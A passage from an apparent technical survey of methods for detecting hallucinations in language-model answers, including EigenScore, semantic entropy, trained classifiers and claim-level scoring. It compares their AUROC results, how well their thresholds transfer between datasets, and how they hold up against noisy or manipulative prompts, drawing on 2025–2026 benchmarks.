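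Another option is to ask the model to check its own answer. BSDetector combines this self-assessment with agreement among samples. Ou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on school mathematics and found an AUROC of 0.810 for BSDetector and 0.685 for the degree score. On TriviaQA, the two were almost level, at 0.582 and 0.573. A model can often recheck a calculation, but it gets no new evidence from rereading a wrong answer to a factual question.

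SAPLMA's result on TruthfulQA makes trained classifiers the most promising of these remedies. A classifier can learn to separate right from wrong answers even when all the samples for a question are identical, if the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers. But *OpenHalDet* trained SAPLMA on 60% of each dataset and tested it on questions from the same source. The classifier may partly have learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and that knowledge would be less useful on new topics.

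### Prompts with many right answers

A diversity score is too low when the model repeats the same error and too high when a prompt has several right answers. For example, if a user asks for the name of a Dutch painter, the model may name ten different painters in ten samples. The log-determinant is then close to its maximum, even though every answer is right.

Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation that comes from the question or the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. Ou and colleagues explain that further training can reduce epistemic uncertainty but typically not aleatoric uncertainty. A log-determinant doesn't distinguish between the two. Semantic Volume has a separate test for ambiguous questions, but it also flagged most clear questions.

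Summaries are a practical example, because a document has many acceptable one-sentence summaries. On XSum, a set of news articles, *OpenHalDet* reports AUROCs for EigenScore of 0.50 to 0.54 on four models, little better than guessing. Most other detectors also did poorly there, and even the trained classifiers scored below 0.68, so part of the problem may be that summaries are hard to mark as simply right or wrong.

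The evidence on computer programs conflicts. A programming task usually has many correct solutions, which may share little text. Ou and colleagues used unit tests to check the programs that models wrote for HumanEval's 164 problems. The degree score had an AUROC of 0.614 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.546 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.415 for DeepSeek-V3. The last figure is below 0.5, so DeepSeek-V3's varied programs were, if anything, slightly more likely to be correct, although with so few problems this could be chance.

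EigenScore looks better on code in *OpenHalDet*, where it averages 0.67 over four models and two sets of problems, but the labels may account for some of this. The benchmark used GPT-4o-mini to mark all answers, including programs, by comparing them with reference answers. If it rejected correct programs that differed from the reference, this would have favored any score that treats variety as a sign of error. Running the programs to check them avoids this problem. It also makes samples easier to compare well, since two programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs can count as the same answer.

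### Answers that contain many claims

Long answers combine harmless variety with real uncertainty. Ten biographies of Rembrandt may include different facts and use different wording, but they should all give the same year of birth. A single score for the whole biography can't show which claims are doubtful.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested ways to score each claim separately. Their most effective procedure works as follows:

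1. A language model splits the long answer into individual claims.
2. For each claim, the model that wrote the answer generates a question to which the claim is the answer, such as "When was Rembrandt born?"
3. The same model answers the new question without seeing the claim.
4. If the new answer matches the claim, an ordinary uncertainty score for that question becomes the score of the claim. If it doesn't match, the claim gets a very high score.

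Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores worked better than writing only one. The procedure also worked better than scoring the claim against the original prompt. It turns an open-ended prompt into short factual questions, which suit these scores best.

Diversity scores were worse at ranking claims in long answers than at ranking answers to trivia questions. The tests covered 50 prompts from each of two datasets, and results were better for biographies than for a broader mix of topics.

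The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Checking an answer with 20 claims, using five questions per claim and ten samples per question, requires generating 1,000 short answers. The procedure makes most sense for text that someone will publish or act on, where checking each claim by hand would cost more.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

A score can rank answers well and still fail in practice because the threshold is wrong. Bakman and colleagues measured this for 19 uncertainty methods. They chose a threshold on 500 labelled questions to catch a given share of the wrong answers, then checked what share it caught on 1,000 other questions. If the target is 80% and the threshold catches only 50%, the error is 0.30. They averaged this error over all targets from 0 to 100%.

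A threshold that catches every wrong answer, or none, whatever the target, would have an average error of 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA:

| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Degree score | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
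| Sum of Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 |

EigenScore does about as well as the other methods when its threshold comes from the same kind of question it is tested on, but it has the largest error of all 19 methods when the threshold comes from school mathematics.

Sensitivity to wording may again be the cause. Mathematics solutions are long and rarely repeat word for word, so the log-determinant of a set of them can be high even when every sample reaches the right result. A threshold high enough to accept such solutions could also accept contradictory answers to a trivia question, as the earlier painter example suggests. Semantic entropy has a more stable scale because it is zero whenever all the samples fall into one group, regardless of their length.

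Users should therefore set the threshold on questions like the ones the system will receive, and set it again when those questions change. A system that handles both trivia and mathematics may need a separate threshold for each. Setting these thresholds requires labelled examples of each type of question, which reduces the appeal of a score that needs no training.

### Typos, earlier messages and hostile prompts

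Ordinary noise in the prompt does little harm. Bakman and colleagues changed one or two characters in each question, and most methods ranked answers about as well as before. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the conversation also made little difference, even when they were about a different subject.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. Instructions that push a model to sound certain can change its probabilities and sampled answers without making the answers more accurate. In the experiments, these prompts made many of the scores less reliable. Methods based on token probabilities declined most on GPT-4o-mini, while methods that compare the text of sampled answers declined less.

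Bakman and colleagues did not test UMPIRE, but their results suggest its probability term may be more vulnerable than its volume term. If so, a system exposed to untrusted text could compare the two terms and treat a sudden gap between them as a warning.

A developer who tells an assistant to give clear and direct answers may accidentally have the same effect as deliberate manipulation. The score is worth testing again whenever the standing instructions change, using the exact prompt that the system will use.

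### Standing in the 2026 benchmarks

*OpenHalDet* and *The Origins of Stochasticity* provide the broadest recent comparisons, but only *OpenHalDet* tests a log-determinant score. *The Origins of Stochasticity* lists EigenScore in its survey of methods but doesn't test it. Its "EigV" is a different measure, the sum of Laplacian eigenvalues. Neither benchmark includes Semantic Volume or UMPIRE.

The next table averages the AUROCs from *OpenHalDet* over Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B:

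| Task | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Perplexity | SAPLMA (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science theorems | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
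| Code | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Choosing and calling software tools | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Lexical similarity does about as well as EigenScore or better on every task except code. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beats EigenScore on five of the eight tasks. On Qwen3-8B, EigenScore ranks eleventh of 17 entries by average AUROC over all the datasets.

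The benchmark's settings probably put EigenScore at a disadvantage. The benchmark keeps the original jitter of 0.001 but samples five answers instead of ten, and it uses the less effective hidden states described earlier. The low ranking therefore applies to this version of EigenScore, and a better-tuned version might rank higher.

Semantic entropy has a similar problem in this benchmark, most visibly on mathematics. The program weights each sample by the probability of the whole answer, without adjusting for length. Two long solutions with log-probabilities of −40 and −50 get weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. If they reach different results, their entropy is still almost zero, while equal weights would give 0.69.

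Some datasets are also very small after the benchmark splits them for training and testing. A fifth of HumanEval is only 33 problems. For HotpotQA, the AUROCs reported for Qwen3-8B are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests each was computed from no more than 128 pairs of right and wrong answers. Differences of a few hundredths on such small datasets mean little.

Ou and colleagues report better results for agreement scores in general. On the small Qwen and Llama models, the degree score and the sum of Laplacian eigenvalues had the best average ranks over seven measures when the models answered directly. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, both reached an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.814 for semantic entropy. These results show that comparing samples can work well on a small model, but they aren't evidence that the determinant does.

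Their figures for eccentricity need checking before anyone relies on them. In the same test, eccentricity had an AUROC of 0.261, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it uses the same comparisons between answers. Reversing the order of its scores would give 0.739, so the program may have treated high uncertainty as low. Bakman and colleagues found that eccentricity was among the most stable scores when thresholds set on one dataset were used on another.

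### Combining scores with different weaknesses

Since the best detector changes with the task, using several at once is a natural response. Bakman and colleagues combined all 19 of their methods, using 100 labelled examples to put the scores on a common scale. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one:

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini |
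|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of the raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average after rescaling | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

For the third row, they subtracted each score's average and divided by its standard deviation. For the last row, they first converted each score into an estimated probability that the answer was right, then fitted a weight for each one.

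The linear model equalled or beat the best single method in all four tests, though the gains were modest. This is useful because a developer rarely knows in advance which single method will be best. Averaging the raw scores makes the results worse because the methods use different scales. A log-determinant can be a large negative number while a probability lies between 0 and 1, so the log-determinant would dominate the average.

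A combined uncertainty score should include signals that fail in different ways. Adding semantic entropy to a log-determinant may reduce the effect of wording, but neither detects errors that the model repeats across samples. A trained classifier or an external fact-check can catch some of these errors, but the classifier needs labelled examples and the fact-check needs access to reliable sources.
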